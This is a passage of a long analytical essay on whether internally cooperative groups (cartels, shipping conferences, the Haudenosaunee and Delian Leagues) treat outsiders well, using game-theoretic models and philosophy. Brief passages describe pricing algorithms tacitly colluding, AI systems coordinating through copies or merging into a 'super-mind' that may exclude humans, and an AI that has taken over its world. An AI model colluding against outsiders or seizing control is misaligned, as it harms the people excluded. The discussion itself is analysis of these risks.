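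That October ADM's vice chairman, Michael Andreas, threatened to flood the market unless Ajinomoto agreed to divide sales in a way that let ADM grow. Ajinomoto agreed. The plan divided an expected 1994 market of 245,000 tons, giving Ajinomoto 84,000 tons, ADM 67,000, Kyowa Hakko 46,000, Sewon 34,000 and Cheil 14,000. Cheil held out until the others offered it 17,000. Every month the producers telephoned their sales figures to a manager at Ajinomoto, Kanji Mimoto. Any firm that sold more than its quota would have to buy an amount equal to the excess from firms that had sold less than theirs. Mimoto later testified that, with each firm's quantity guaranteed, cutting the price was "very silly". The price held in early 1994, and every firm ended the year close to its quota.

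Griffin (2000), a Justice Department official, played the FBI's secret recordings of the firms' meetings to an audience of lawyers. At one meeting in Hawaii, Griffin said, the firms set the American price at $1.16 a pound, starting the next day. At another, in Atlanta, they joked that the empty chairs were for their biggest customers and the FBI.

Kanne quotes one recording on which ADM's president, James Randall, told an executive of the company's largest competitor, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy." Griffin adds that Randall called this a slogan that had "penetrated the whole company". Taken literally, it combines high regard for members with hostility to outsiders, but the members did not treat one another as friends. Kanne writes that the executives spied on each other, lied and cheated, and hired prostitutes to gather information from competitors. Socrates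 thought that complete scoundrels could not act together at all. These men did so for three years by auditing one another, although a defender of Plato could reply that keeping to a quota is itself a minor form of justice.

Some of ADM's salespeople apparently got on well with customers, but the company kept this from affecting prices. According to the Illinois Legal Times, Andreas said on tape that top executives kept tight control of prices because the company did not trust its salespeople, who made friends with the buyers. He also urged Ajinomoto to centralise its own pricing.

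The cartel came to light because Mark Whitacre, who ran ADM's lysine business, was embezzling millions from the company. He covered this up by inventing a story that Ajinomoto had planted a saboteur in the plant. ADM's chief executive believed the story and called the CIA, which passed the matter to the FBI. Whitacre confessed to the agents that he had made it up and, to save himself, agreed to record the cartel's meetings. Without his embezzlement, the cartel might have gone on overcharging farmers for years.

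Estimates of the harm vary. Klein (2000), in *The Antitrust Division's International Anti-Cartel Enforcement Program*, said that prices rose by 70 per cent in the first six months and doubled over the whole conspiracy, but by the court's figures the first increase, from 70 cents to $1.05, was 50 per cent. The economist John Connor (1997), in *The Global Lysine Price-Fixing Conspiracy of 1992–1995*, estimated the overcharge to buyers at $70 million or more. Any estimate of the overcharge requires a guess at what lysine would have cost without the cartel. The price-war low of 70 cents is a doubtful baseline, because sellers may not have been able to sustain it.

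The penalties were larger than that minimum. Connor puts fines, damages and legal costs at more than $200 million. ADM paid a $100 million criminal fine, then the largest in American antitrust history, according to the Department of Justice's *Archer Daniels Midland Co. to Plead Guilty and Pay $100 Million* (1996). The fine also covered a second cartel, in citric acid, and the Los Angeles Times' *ADM Probe Goes On Despite Settlement* gives lysine's share as $70 million. Andreas and a colleague, Terrance Wilson, received two-year prison sentences, which the appeals court considered too short.

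### Buyers and would-be entrants

A cartel has two kinds of outsider: buyers and firms that want to enter the market. Buyers want more competition, but a new firm may be just as happy to join the cartel. If a fourth identical firm entered the market in the example and all four competed, the price would fall to 28. If the cartel instead gave the newcomer an equal share, the price would stay at 55 and each firm would earn 506.25. Each founding member would earn 168.75 less than before, and buyers would gain nothing. ADM broke an old cartel by entering its market, which greatly benefited buyers, and then helped to build a new one.

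A cartel can also fight a newcomer by cutting prices until it leaves. Buyers benefit during the fight but face higher prices afterwards if the newcomer is driven out. Scott Morton (1996), in *Entry and Predation*, studied how British shipping cartels decided whether to start such price wars between 1879 and 1929, when cartel agreements were legal and members openly signed contracts. These cartels, called conferences, controlled scheduled shipping from Britain to India, South Africa and the Far East. Each had roughly five to fifteen member lines, which agreed on freight rates and sailing schedules. Many lines also paid part of their revenue, typically half, into a common pool and divided it by agreed shares, so each had less to gain by taking a partner's cargo.

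The shipping conferences kept customers with a deferred rebate, usually 10 per cent of a merchant's freight charges over six months. To receive it, the merchant had to ship exclusively with the conference during those six months and for another six or nine, so trying a new line meant losing the rebate.

Scott Morton found 47 cases in which a new line entered a conference's route. In 14 of them the conference started a price war, which typically lasted about three months and cut rates by half. Six of the 14 entrants left, and the conference eventually admitted the other eight. Lines less than five years old were about 36 per cent more likely to face a price war than older ones. Large lines and lines that arrived when trade was growing were less likely to face one. Scott Morton thinks this best fits the "long purse" theory, in which a cartel fights when it expects the newcomer to run out of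 money first. With only 14 wars, the estimates are imprecise. But letters between members of one conference support her reading of their intentions. In them, the members discuss "punishing" a line called Strick by forcing it to accept loss-making rates.

Social status mattered as well as money. Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, found that the conferences were 40 per cent less likely to attack entrants whose owners had high status. High status might have suggested that an owner had more money, or it might have made the owner seem more likely to keep an agreement. Either way, the conferences were gentler with outsiders who had more to offer or could do more damage. This also matters for repeated dealings between a strong group and a weak outsider.

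### Exclusion and collusion

Researchers who want to make people and machines better at cooperating face the same problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) says that skill at cooperation benefits those who cooperate, by definition, but may harm anyone they exclude. Reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust each other. Lobbyists may work together to transfer wealth to themselves without creating more. Greater cohesion in one country can endanger its rivals. Dafoe and colleagues also warn about cooperation that undermines useful competition, such as students sharing answers in an exam.

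Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that collusion has no universally accepted definition. They write that it generally means secret cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, and that most classic cases also break a law, rule or ethical standard. For the question of how groups treat outsiders, the harm to others matters more than the secrecy, since the shipping conferences harmed outsiders openly, as most conquering armies do.

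Collusion can also be tacit, where the parties never communicate. Hammond and colleagues describe petrol stations in Germany that began using price-setting software in 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. If so, the stations' owners need not have liked, trusted or even spoken to one another.

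Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make the world better off. One of their arguments is that helping the cooperators is a first-order effect, while harm to outsiders is only second-order. But an indirect effect can be larger than a direct one. In the three-firm example, buyers lose two and a half times what the firms gain.

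Their condition that the gains be widely shared does more to support the conclusion. If the buyers in the example could also act together, they could offer the firms 600 a round to go back to competing. The firms would be 93.75 better off than under the cartel, and the buyers 665.63 better off. On this view, buyers suffer because the sellers are organised and the buyers are not. Still, the buyers would be paying 600 a round for competition they had before the firms began to cooperate.

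Dafoe and colleagues also argue from history that larger cooperative structures have tended to be more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. Human groups, for example, have grown from tribes to cities to states. They conclude that better cooperation plausibly favours forms that are more inclusive and broadly beneficial. But greater inclusion doesn't help the people who are still left out. The lysine producers' arrangement grew from three firms to five, but it still included no farmers.

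### Are cartels a fair comparison?

Some cartels are durable, though one could object that cartels in general are too fragile to tell us much about civilisations, which may last for centuries. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed the evidence and found an average life of about five years, but few cartels were close to average. Many collapsed within a year, while many others lasted much longer. Cheating or poor monitoring only occasionally ended a cartel, although many economists have assumed that the temptation to cheat soon destroys one. Levenstein and Suslow write that new entrants and the need to renegotiate when economic conditions changed were greater difficulties. Price wars often grew out of this bargaining, and cartels whose organisation was flexible enough to adapt were more likely to survive.

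*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a later study of international cartels, separates cartels that competition authorities ended from those that ended for other reasons, such as defection, dissension and entry by new firms. Cartels with a scheme for compensating members were less likely to break up, while those that had to punish cheats were more likely to. This goes against the view that stability depends on harsh retaliation. The lysine producers' buy-back rule probably did more to hold their cartel together than Andreas's threats, although his threats helped bring the rule about.

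These figures cover only discovered cartels. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most published estimates put the share of cartels uncovered since the Second World War at between 10 and 33 per cent. The undiscovered majority may well be better run. Klein said that most of the international cartels his division had prosecuted or was investigating had apparently lasted at least five to ten years, and that the vitamin, lysine and graphite cartels would still have been running if the authorities had not caught them. As a prosecutor, he had an interest in making this argument, but the three shipping conferences offer some support for it, since they stayed intact throughout the fifty years Scott Morton studied.

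Cartels are also fragile for a reason that does not apply to civilisations. A modern cartel cannot sue a member that breaks its quota, and it has to hide its records. A state has courts, police and tax collectors. If a group can charge outsiders more because its members are disciplined, a state should be able to do so for longer than a cartel.

Another objection is that a cartel exists only to make money, whereas a civilisation has many purposes and includes many kinds of people. The worked example partly supports this objection. If the firms' owners also bought the product, they would lose as buyers some of what they gained as sellers. If they made more than 40 per cent of all purchases, the cartel price would leave them worse off as a group. A society that includes most of the people its policies affect therefore has a selfish reason to avoid such waste.

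A society can often direct the harm from its cartels at outsiders, for instance by selling cheaply at home and at high prices abroad. Governments have been willing to protect firms that overcharge foreigners. Klein recalled that, until the 1990s, foreign governments often responded to US investigations of cartels that had overcharged American buyers by defending their own companies and threatening to use laws that would block the inquiry. By 2000, more than 80 countries had antitrust laws, most of which were less than ten years old.

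Cartels also typically do less damage than the one in the example, whose price is 69 per cent above the competitive one. In Connor's survey of 2,041 estimates, as summarised by the American Antitrust Institute, the median overcharge was 23 per cent, and 6 per cent of cartel episodes showed none. A cartel can also only set the terms on which it sells. Lysine buyers could feed their animals soy or fish meal instead. Even at the full cartel price, the buyers in the example keep a surplus of 1,012.50, which a civilisation with an army can take as well.

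## When restraint toward outsiders pays

A group that cares nothing for outsiders may still leave them in peace because it would lose more by attacking than it would gain. A cartel member makes much the same calculation when deciding whether to undercut its partners. But unlike a cheated partner, which can always cut its own price in reply, some outsiders have no way to respond.

### Attack or peace

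Suppose a well-coordinated group deals with the same outsiders round after round. Peace brings it R per round, mainly from trade. A single attack brings T in the round when it happens and s in every round afterwards. As in the cartel example, δ is the weight on the next round. Lasting peace is then worth R / (1 − δ), and an attack is worth T + δs / (1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that peace pays at least as well when

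R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δs

The right-hand side is an average of the immediate gain and the aftermath. The more patient the group, the more the aftermath counts.

With T = 5 and R = 3, s might be only 1 if the outsiders can retaliate, because trade has stopped and the group has a border to defend. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so peace is worth keeping if δ is at least 0.5. If the attack removes the outsiders and the group moves onto their land, s might be 4. The condition is then 3 ≥ 5 − δ, which would need a δ of at least 2. Since δ cannot be more than 1, attacking leaves the group better off however patient it is.

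| Payoff per round after an attack (s) | Lowest δ at which peace pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 or more | None below 1 |

Far-sighted rulers are therefore gentler only when s is below R. A very patient group cares almost entirely about the aftermath, so in effect it compares R with s. Outsiders are safe from such a group if they can make the aftermath unpleasant, or if they are worth more to it as free trading partners than as conquered subjects. Being useful alone does not protect them, since s includes any tribute or forced labour the conqueror can extract.

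No attacker knows s in advance. If an attack removes the outsiders with probability p and otherwise provokes retaliation, the expected value of s is 1 + 3p. At δ = 0.9, the group does better by keeping the peace if p is below about 0.59. Peace can therefore be the better choice even when the outsiders couldn't win a war, as long as they have a fair chance of surviving one. But if they are helpless now and likely to be well armed in twenty years, the group has reason both to befriend them and to attack while it still can.

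Better internal coordination can change every term in the condition. It makes the group's promises more reliable, which raises R, and stable institutions may lengthen its horizon, which raises δ. Coordination also stops a few raiders from keeping the booty while everyone else suffers the reprisals. But a better-organised army takes more in an attack (T) and holds what it has taken with less effort (s). The peaceful effects may well be stronger when outsiders can retaliate. If outsiders are helpless, patience cannot make peace the better option, and better organisation may only make conquest more profitable.

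### How much regard would be enough

Regard for outsiders (γ) can protect them when self-interest would not. Suppose the outsiders get 3 per round in peace and nothing from the attack onwards. At δ = 0.9, the group averages 3 per round if it keeps the peace and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1 if it attacks and removes the outsiders. It gains 1.1 by attacking and the outsiders lose 3, so it will keep the peace if 3γ is at least 1.1, which means γ must be at least about 0.37. Greater patience lowers this threshold, but never below a third.

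This fairly modest regard is enough because the attack destroys much more than it gains. If the outsiders were poorer and got only 1 per round in peace, γ would have to be 1.1, so the outsiders with least to lose need the most goodwill to be spared. Loyalty among members also raises the threshold. If a fellow member gains as much as the ruler, and the ruler counts that gain in full (α = 1), γ must reach 0.73 for the ruler to spare the original outsiders.

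Goodwill hardly matters when the outsiders can retaliate. With s = 1 and the other figures unchanged, the group keeps the peace even if it hates them, unless γ falls below about −0.53. A long peace with a well-armed neighbour is therefore poor evidence of how a group would treat a defenceless one.

### Hume's powerless creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, reached the case of the defenceless outsider through a broader argument that rules about property and promises exist only because they are useful. He tested this by imagining conditions in which they would be useless. If nature supplied everything in abundance, or if everyone loved everyone else as much as themselves, nobody would have invented such rules. After a shipwreck, people ignore the rules and seize whatever might save their lives. In war, both sides drop them because neither benefits from them any longer,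 and a civilised nation fighting enemies who observe no rules must drop even the laws of war.

Hume imagines a species living among humans that is rational but so weak, in body and mind, that it could never make us feel the effects of its resentment. "The laws of humanity" would require us to treat these creatures gently, but we would not be bound by justice toward them, and they could own nothing that we wanted. He would not call this arrangement a society, because he thinks a society requires some degree of equality. *Hume on Resentment* adds that the creatures could obey, hand over their possessions and resent their inferior position, but would neither take part in nor benefit from the conventions that create rights.

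In the terms used above, these creatures cannot bring s below R, so everything depends on γ. Hume likewise calls our compassion and kindness "the only check" on our power over them. He thinks animals are plainly in this position. He writes that Europeans were tempted by their superiority over the American Indians to imagine that the Indians were in the same position, and that they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests he thought they were mistaken. But the laws of humanity, which were supposed to protect those whom justice did not, evidently failed to protect the Indians too.

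Hume's remaining example is women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery. He writes that men are strong enough to maintain this as long as they are united, but that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" and win a share of the rights of society. His explanation, which relies on women's charms, is dated. But it makes women's safety depend on disunity among men, much as the lysine buyers' safety depended on disunity among the sellers.

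Hume also describes how justice spreads. Rules that begin within a family extend to a whole society when families unite, but they have no force beyond that society, where they are useless. If several societies then begin to deal with one another for mutual advantage, the boundaries of justice widen again. This is a plausible theory of moral progress, but it makes progress depend on trade and contact. On this account, a perfectly ordered society with no use for its neighbours would have no reason to extend its rules to them.

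### Gauthier's bargain

Hume could appeal to humanity where justice did not apply, but the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to base morality on self-interest alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, his *Morals by Agreement* (1986) derives moral rules from a bargain that rational people would strike even if none of them cared about the others. Contractarianism is any theory that grounds moral rules in such an agreement. Gauthier argues that everyone gains if everyone keeps the rules, so it is rational to become someone who keeps them with others who are disposed to do the same.

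Gauthier's bargainers measure each party's concession as a share of the most it could have gained, and choose the terms that make the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose one party can produce 4 alone, another can produce 1, and together they can produce 10. The stronger party could claim at most 9, since the weaker would refuse anything below 1. Similarly, the weaker could claim at most 6. The bargain gives them 6.5 and 3.5, so each gives up half of its possible gain of 5. In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating this as a bargaining problem and proposed making the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, which produces the same split here.

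Now suppose that the two can produce only 5 together. The weaker party has nothing to offer, so they have nothing to bargain over, and the stronger one might do better by taking the other's 1. Gauthier adapts a rule from Locke to forbid this: nobody may enter a bargain having improved their own position by worsening someone else's. But his reason for the rule is that people will not reliably keep an agreement that began in coercion. A stronger party that wants no agreement does not need to worry about whether the weaker one would keep it.

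According to Koons (1994), Gauthier's case for justice depends on two conditions. Everyone must be worse off under universal injustice than under universal justice, and each person must have a reasonable chance of telling what kind of decision-maker the others are. Both conditions are easier to meet among members of a settled society than between members and outsiders, because members usually have a lot to lose from the society's collapse and know one another's records. A conqueror with s = 4 and R = 3 is better off under injustice, so the first condition fails however well the two sides understand each other.

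Critics consider this exclusion a serious fault in the theory because it threatens to leave severely disabled people, the global poor and animals without any claim to justice. *David Gauthiers kontraktualistische Moralbegründung*, a German critique of the theory, accepts that contractarians cannot avoid some such unwelcome implications, for instance about slavery and the protection of animals. It argues that whether to accept them depends on whether practical reason is only a matter of finding means to one's own ends. A reader who rejects that view of reason has little reason to accept the exclusion.

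### Ways of bringing the weak into the agreement

Eggers points out in *Applied ethics* that for Gauthier and other modern contractarians the agreement is purely hypothetical. An inability to give express consent therefore does not by itself exclude animals or small children. The harder question is why self-interested parties would agree to protect someone from whom they expect no benefit.

Lawrence Becker replies that critics greatly overestimate how many people have nothing to offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that most disabled people can contribute, or could with rehabilitation or suitable accommodation, so including them benefits everyone. For the rest, he proposes a form of social insurance, which is worth paying for because anyone might need it. The encyclopedia's objection is that people who know they are healthy would not agree to pay the same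 premiums as people at greater risk. The insurance argument is weaker still for foreigners, because a healthy citizen of a conquering empire may become disabled but is unlikely to become one of the conquered.

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that people who depend on others can choose to put aside their fear of betrayal, and that doing so helps create a climate of trust in which agreements need less enforcement. This would give a strong group some reason to treat the weak well. However, the argument assumes that people who become disposed to cooperate are no longer disposed to cheat, even when they would gain by it. If that were generally true, good order among members would extend to outsiders much more readily than the history of colonial trade suggests.

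Andrew Cohen's reply does not require the weak party to contribute anything. In his example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. If Jane wants the agreement enough, she acquires a duty to Rosko himself. Outsiders could gain protection in the same way if members who are too useful to ignore have relatives abroad or object to conquest on principle. Julia Tanner objects that this makes the standing of the weak depend on what the strong happen to care about. Bob, for example, may insist on protection for dogs but not rats.

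Contractarians can also argue that oppression is wasteful. The philosopher Charles Mills described white supremacy as the product of an actual, often implicit, contract among white people to exploit everyone else. A follower of Gauthier can reply that such a contract is irrational, because cooperating with the excluded could have benefited both sides. But the stronger side can still gain from oppression that reduces the combined benefit. Ertürk, in *Asymmetric Power and Rent Seeking*, argues that a powerful trader may do best when the total gains from trade are smaller than they could be. If free trade yields 10, split equally, and domination yields 7, of which the dominant side keeps 6, that side has no selfish reason to prefer free trade.

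### Millidge's conditions for cooperative values

The contractarians ask what rational parties would agree to, but one can also ask what kinds of parties competition tends to produce. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the transcript of a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) argues that competition often produces cooperation and, with it, values that humans would recognise. Millidge was responding to a fear associated with the writer Scott Alexander, that competition among many AI systems would strip away every value except the drive to acquire resources and reproduce.

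Millidge replies that human values themselves came out of fierce competition. Individuals in a group are much stronger than individuals who fight alone, so selection favours traits that hold groups together. Affection supports reciprocity, and anger makes people punish cheats. Envy helps stop any one member from becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Cultures then turn these drives into teachable ideas such as honour, duty and justice. Any society of competing agents might arrive at something similar, just as unrelated species have evolved similar organs.

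Millidge does not expect this to happen everywhere and gives six conditions for it. They hold quite well inside an organised society, but several fail in its dealings with outsiders.

| Condition | Among members | Toward outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Members can combine against one who grows too strong | Fails if the group is stronger than everyone who might combine against it |
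| Gains from trade | Common, since members specialise | Present only if outsiders have something the group wants and cannot simply take |
| Cheating is possible, but others can prevent or punish it | Courts and neighbours do this | Often no court will hear an outsider's complaint |
| Memory and reputation | Members meet again and again | Strong for regular trading partners, weak for a people the group meets once |
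| Good communication | A common language and shared institutions | Often poor, especially at first contact |
| Limited ability to calculate | Simple rules such as "do not steal" save effort | The rules may stop at the boundary, and leaders can study a rare decision such as war case by case |

Equal power matters most to whether restraint toward outsiders pays. Millidge notes that being stronger than any one other party is far from being stronger than all of them combined, and that coalitions form when a party is between the two. If one party has a strength of 30 and three others have 20 each, the three can restrain the strongest by combining against it. But if the strongest recruits two of them, the alliance has a strength of 70 and the party left out has 20. The coalition protects its members, but the remaining party cannot resist it.

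Millidge thinks of moral rules as shortcuts. Stealing usually provokes retaliation, and since nobody can work out every exception, people adopt a general rule against it. Agents that could calculate each case might still cooperate, but they would have no values in the ordinary sense, only a continuing estimate of when to defect. Outsiders might benefit from a rule that people apply without thinking, but a rule against stealing from one's own people is almost as simple and would not protect them.

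Later in the talk, Millidge considers what would happen if coordination became much easier. A pharaoh who sends out an army has to trust a general who may want the throne and officials who may keep the taxes, and these problems have limited the size of empires. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Many minds might also merge into a "super-mind", as single cells once combined into animals. Millidge suggests that the super-mind would reflect the values of the minds that joined, since none would join otherwise.

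A reader replied that a mind with 1 per cent of the bargaining power might merge in return for 1 per cent of the weight in the combined goals. By that reasoning, a being with no bargaining power would get no weight. Disloyal generals and dishonest tax collectors in Egypt have presumably protected many of its neighbours, and better coordination would remove that protection too.

### Useful cooperation and real friendship

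Several readers of Millidge's talk accepted that AI systems might cooperate with one another but doubted that humans would benefit. One reader could imagine machines with trust, reputations and even something like affection, but saw no good reason to expect their coalitions to include people. The same reader observed that corporations already have reputations and make agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another suggested that competition had produced goodness among humans of similar power, but found our treatment of other animals much less encouraging.

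A longer reply distinguishes valuing friendship for its own sake from finding friendly behaviour useful. People who only find it useful may work this out each time or act from habit, but the reader considers such habits very fragile. For example, children learn to ask their parents for lifts but stop when they grow up. Allies who cooperate out of calculation will likewise betray one another as soon as betrayal pays, and those who cooperate out of habit will do so once the idea occurs to them.

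In the attack-or-peace example, suppose that outsiders lose the ability to retaliate, so that s rises from 1 to 4. A calculating group attacks at once, and a group acting from useful habit attacks a little later. A group with δ = 0.9 and γ above 0.37 does not attack, although all three groups behaved alike before the change.

A commenter who defends a weaker form of the talk's thesis concedes that competition does not always produce goodness, though it sometimes has in human evolution. The commenter adds that cooperation may be a common outcome, but it "doesn't have to involve humans" or lead to values that we would call good. This weaker thesis largely preserves the argument about cooperation among members but drops any general claim that outsiders will be treated well.

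Millidge's account still has some merit. If caring for others evolved because it was useful, that may explain the origin of the feeling without limiting whom people feel it for. People are fond of pets that will never repay them, for example. But selection only had to make humans care about the people they lived and traded with, and any wider concern would be a by-product that competition might later remove.

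### A stronger party that may be watching

A civilisation that attacks helpless outsiders may still be punished by someone else. *Alien Axiology*, an essay on the values that intelligent species might share, raises the question of what would stop a more intelligent species from dominating us if we had dominated less intelligent ones. It argues that an infinite universe always contains someone more intelligent, so the stable strategy is to refuse to abuse one's power. The essay applies the same reasoning to an AI that has taken over its own world. The people of Melos similarly warned Athens that its own turn might come, but Athens conquered them anyway.

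The attack-or-peace condition gives a rough estimate of how likely punishment must be to make peace the better choice. Suppose that a group has removed some helpless outsiders, so that s is 4. In each later round there is a probability h that a stronger party arrives, learns of the attack and permanently reduces the group's payoff to zero. This party would leave a peaceful group alone. At δ = 0.9, peace gives the higher payoff if h is at least about 4.2 per cent. At δ = 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.34 per cent. A civilisation that thinks very far ahead may therefore have a selfish reason to behave well even if punishment is unlikely.

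But h is small unless three things are all fairly likely. The stronger party has to arrive while the group still cares about the outcome, and even an infinite universe might contain no stronger civilisation close enough to reach the group. The stronger party also has to discover the attack, although the victims may have left no witnesses. Finally, it has to be willing to punish a crime against strangers at some loss to itself. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent per round and the chances of discovery and punishment are 50 per cent each, h is 2.5 per cent and the attack is still worthwhile at δ = 0.9.

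Restraint pays only if the stronger party also treats peaceful groups better than violent ones. If it destroys everyone it meets, restraint offers no protection. The danger then only makes the future less valuable, as a lower δ would, and when s is 4, no δ is high enough to sustain peace. *Alien Axiology* argues that abusing power invites others to do the same, but a conqueror who wants land has reason to attack even a group that has never abused its power.

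It is not obvious why a stronger party would bother to punish anyone. Perhaps it fears a still stronger party that expects it to. But a civilisation that knows it is the strongest has nobody to fear, and so lacks this reason to punish. The second strongest can then expect no punishment from above, and the same reasoning can be repeated down the hierarchy. Uncertainty about rank may prevent this. A commenter on *acausal normalcy*, an essay about norms that civilisations might share without ever being in contact, observes that even powerful beings would be unsure of their rank. The commenter still expects the norms of the more powerful to count for more, and those norms might permit conduct that weaker civilisations hope is forbidden.

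Even a watcher with high moral standards might disagree with the victims about what counts as abuse. *Alien Axiology* sets aside the many extinctions that humans have caused, because most were unintended, and confines its argument to dealings between highly intelligent species. A stronger party might judge those extinctions more harshly, or might not count humans as highly intelligent. In one of the essay's examples, aliens promise not to harm humanity and then kill billions of people. They explain that humans might one day have destroyed them and so prevented them from honouring thousands of future contracts. The survivors answer that a promise is worthless if the promiser may break it for the sake of later ones. A watcher who accepted the aliens' reasoning would see no reason to punish them.

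## Leagues and alliances

Peoples who make a lasting peace no longer have to guard their shared frontiers, so they have warriors and money to spare. Their neighbours may benefit from the calm or become the next target. Outsiders suffered badly from the League of the Haudenosaunee (whom the French called the Iroquois), the league that Athens led against Persia, and the rules that European powers drew up in Berlin for claiming African territory. Modern defence pacts have a better record, though political scientists disagree about how much better.

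### The Haudenosaunee League

The Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca, who lived in what is now upstate New York, had fought one another for generations before they formed the Haudenosaunee League. Crawford (1994), in *A security regime among democracies*, dates the League to 1450 and credits it with about 325 years of peace among the five nations. She compares it with the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers managed their disputes after Napoleon's defeat. She concludes that shared norms and firm institutions do much to reduce the fear that would otherwise lead neighbours to arm against each other. Charles Kupchan, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Enemies Become Friends*, puts the Concert's peace at a little over three decades. The Concert's diplomats called a congress when they thought a crisis needed one, while the Haudenosaunee council met regularly at Onondaga.

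Murphy's *About the Iroquois Constitution* reproduces the Great Law, the League's oral constitution, as Arthur C. Parker published it in 1916. Under its rules, the Mohawk and Seneca lords considered a question first and had to agree unanimously before they passed it to the Oneida and Cayuga lords. The Onondaga lords then confirmed a joint decision or settled a disagreement. If they rejected a joint decision and the other two sides reaffirmed it, the Onondaga had to accept it. No measure could pass if the Mohawk lords protested. When the lords feasted, they used no sharp utensils, in case one of them accidentally cut another.

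Goodwill, the threat of punishment and compensation all helped hold the League together. The Great Law requires lords to yearn for the welfare of "the people of the Confederacy", but it also allows the men of the nations to club to death lords who ignore three warnings. Arthur, in *Where License Reigns With All Impunity*, quotes the French Jesuit François le Mercier, who wrote in 1668 that deputies brought their complaints to the assembly at Onondaga and received satisfaction in mutual gifts.

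The age of this peace is uncertain. Murphy reports dates of 1390 and of 1450 to 1500, while Macmillan's *The Iroquois Constitution* gives about 1142, based on matching an eclipse in oral tradition to a known one. Some archaeologists, who traced the exchange of smoking pipes between Mohawk and Seneca villages, think the League was not complete until around 1600. If the peace held until the American Revolution divided the nations, it could have lasted anywhere from under 200 years to over 600. The League's warriors destroyed the Wendat confederacy after about half a century of peace at home if the latest date is right, or despite five centuries of it if the earliest is.

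The Great Law has a good deal to say about outsiders, and most of it concerns how to bring them in.

| Position under the Great Law | Treatment | Voice in the council |
|---|---|---|
| Founding nation | Peace with the other four | Yes, through its lords |
| Foreigner seeking refuge | Membership of a nation, with nearly equal rights | No |
| Foreign nation that the League admits | Protection, which the council can withdraw | No |
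| Nation that the League conquers | Disarmament, though it may keep its own internal government | No |
| Nation that still refuses the peace at a third council | War until the League wins | No |
| Founding nation that tries to dissolve the League | A warning, then expulsion from League territory | Lost |

Under the League's law, an offer of peace is also an ultimatum. At the third council, the League's war chief asks the foreign chief three more times to accept and, if he still refuses, kills him with a club. The refusal counts as a declaration of war by the foreign chief's nation. If the war exterminates that nation, its land and property pass to the League. A nation that accepts can live in safety, but it has no say in the decisions that bind it. War with settlers had pushed the Tuscarora out of North Carolina. They joined the League as a sixth nation in about 1715 (Murphy's date) but received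 none of the hereditary titles that carried a vote.

Parker's text is doubtful evidence about the seventeenth century, because the written versions date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. It also isn't entirely consistent, since one clause dissolves the League if any nation declines to renew its pledge at a five-yearly meeting, while another makes it treason to try to dissolve it.

### The wars on the Wendat

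Kupchan argues that limits on rulers' power at home help bring lasting peace among states but are not essential, whereas compatible social orders and a sense of common culture are. The Wendat, whom the French called Huron, lived near Georgian Bay on Lake Huron and met both requirements about as well as the five Iroquois nations did. They spoke a related language, grew maize, lived in longhouses and had their own confederacy. But Kupchan also notes that peoples with a common heritage are often bitter rivals.

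Epidemics in the 1630s killed perhaps half the Wendat and many Haudenosaunee. League warriors, some with guns from Dutch traders, raided the Wendat throughout the 1640s, and in March 1649 about a thousand Mohawk and Seneca overran two Wendat villages. The remaining Wendat burned their own settlements and fled, and many starved the next winter. Within a decade the League had also broken up the Petun, Neutral and Erie nations.

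Historians disagree about what the attackers wanted. George Hunt argued in *The Wars of the Iroquois* (1940) that they were fighting over the fur trade. Daniel Richter, in *The Ordeal of the Longhouse* (1992), puts more weight on "mourning war", in which warriors took captives for bereaved families, who could adopt them in place of their dead or torture them to death. Matthew Dennis, in *Cultivating a Landscape of Peace* (1993), takes seriously the League's ambition to make one people out of many. If Richter or Dennis is right, the attackers largely aimed to absorb the Wendat, and Jesuit missionaries in the 1660s reported that adopted people outnumbered the native-born in some League villages. Some writers on genocide nevertheless include the Wendat among its victims.

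The two descriptions are compatible, because raiders can kill hundreds of people, drive thousands into starvation and adopt the survivors as relatives. The Great Law requires adopted people to give up the name of their birth nation and forbids anyone to mention it again, which comes close to what Turchin calls ethnocide. Practice could be milder. For example, one group of Wendat kept its own village among the Seneca.

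Peace among the five nations probably made these wars worse for outsiders. A Mohawk family that had lost a son could no longer replace him with an Oneida captive, so warriors had to look for captives further away. Nations at opposite ends of the League's territory could also send a joint army without fearing for their own villages. But the council did not direct every campaign, and the nations often fought or negotiated separately. Guns also made raids more effective, and disease left more families in mourning. The Wendat had their own council and internal peace, but these did not protect them from an enemy with more firearms.

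### How Athens turned allies into subjects

In 478 BC, soon after the Greeks had repelled a Persian invasion, cities around the Aegean asked Athens to lead them in continuing the war. Their alliance, which historians call the Delian League, kept its treasury and held its meetings on the island of Delos. Some members supplied warships and others paid money. According to the Athenian historian Thucydides, the first assessment was 460 talents a year. At the time, one talent would pay a warship's crew for roughly a month.

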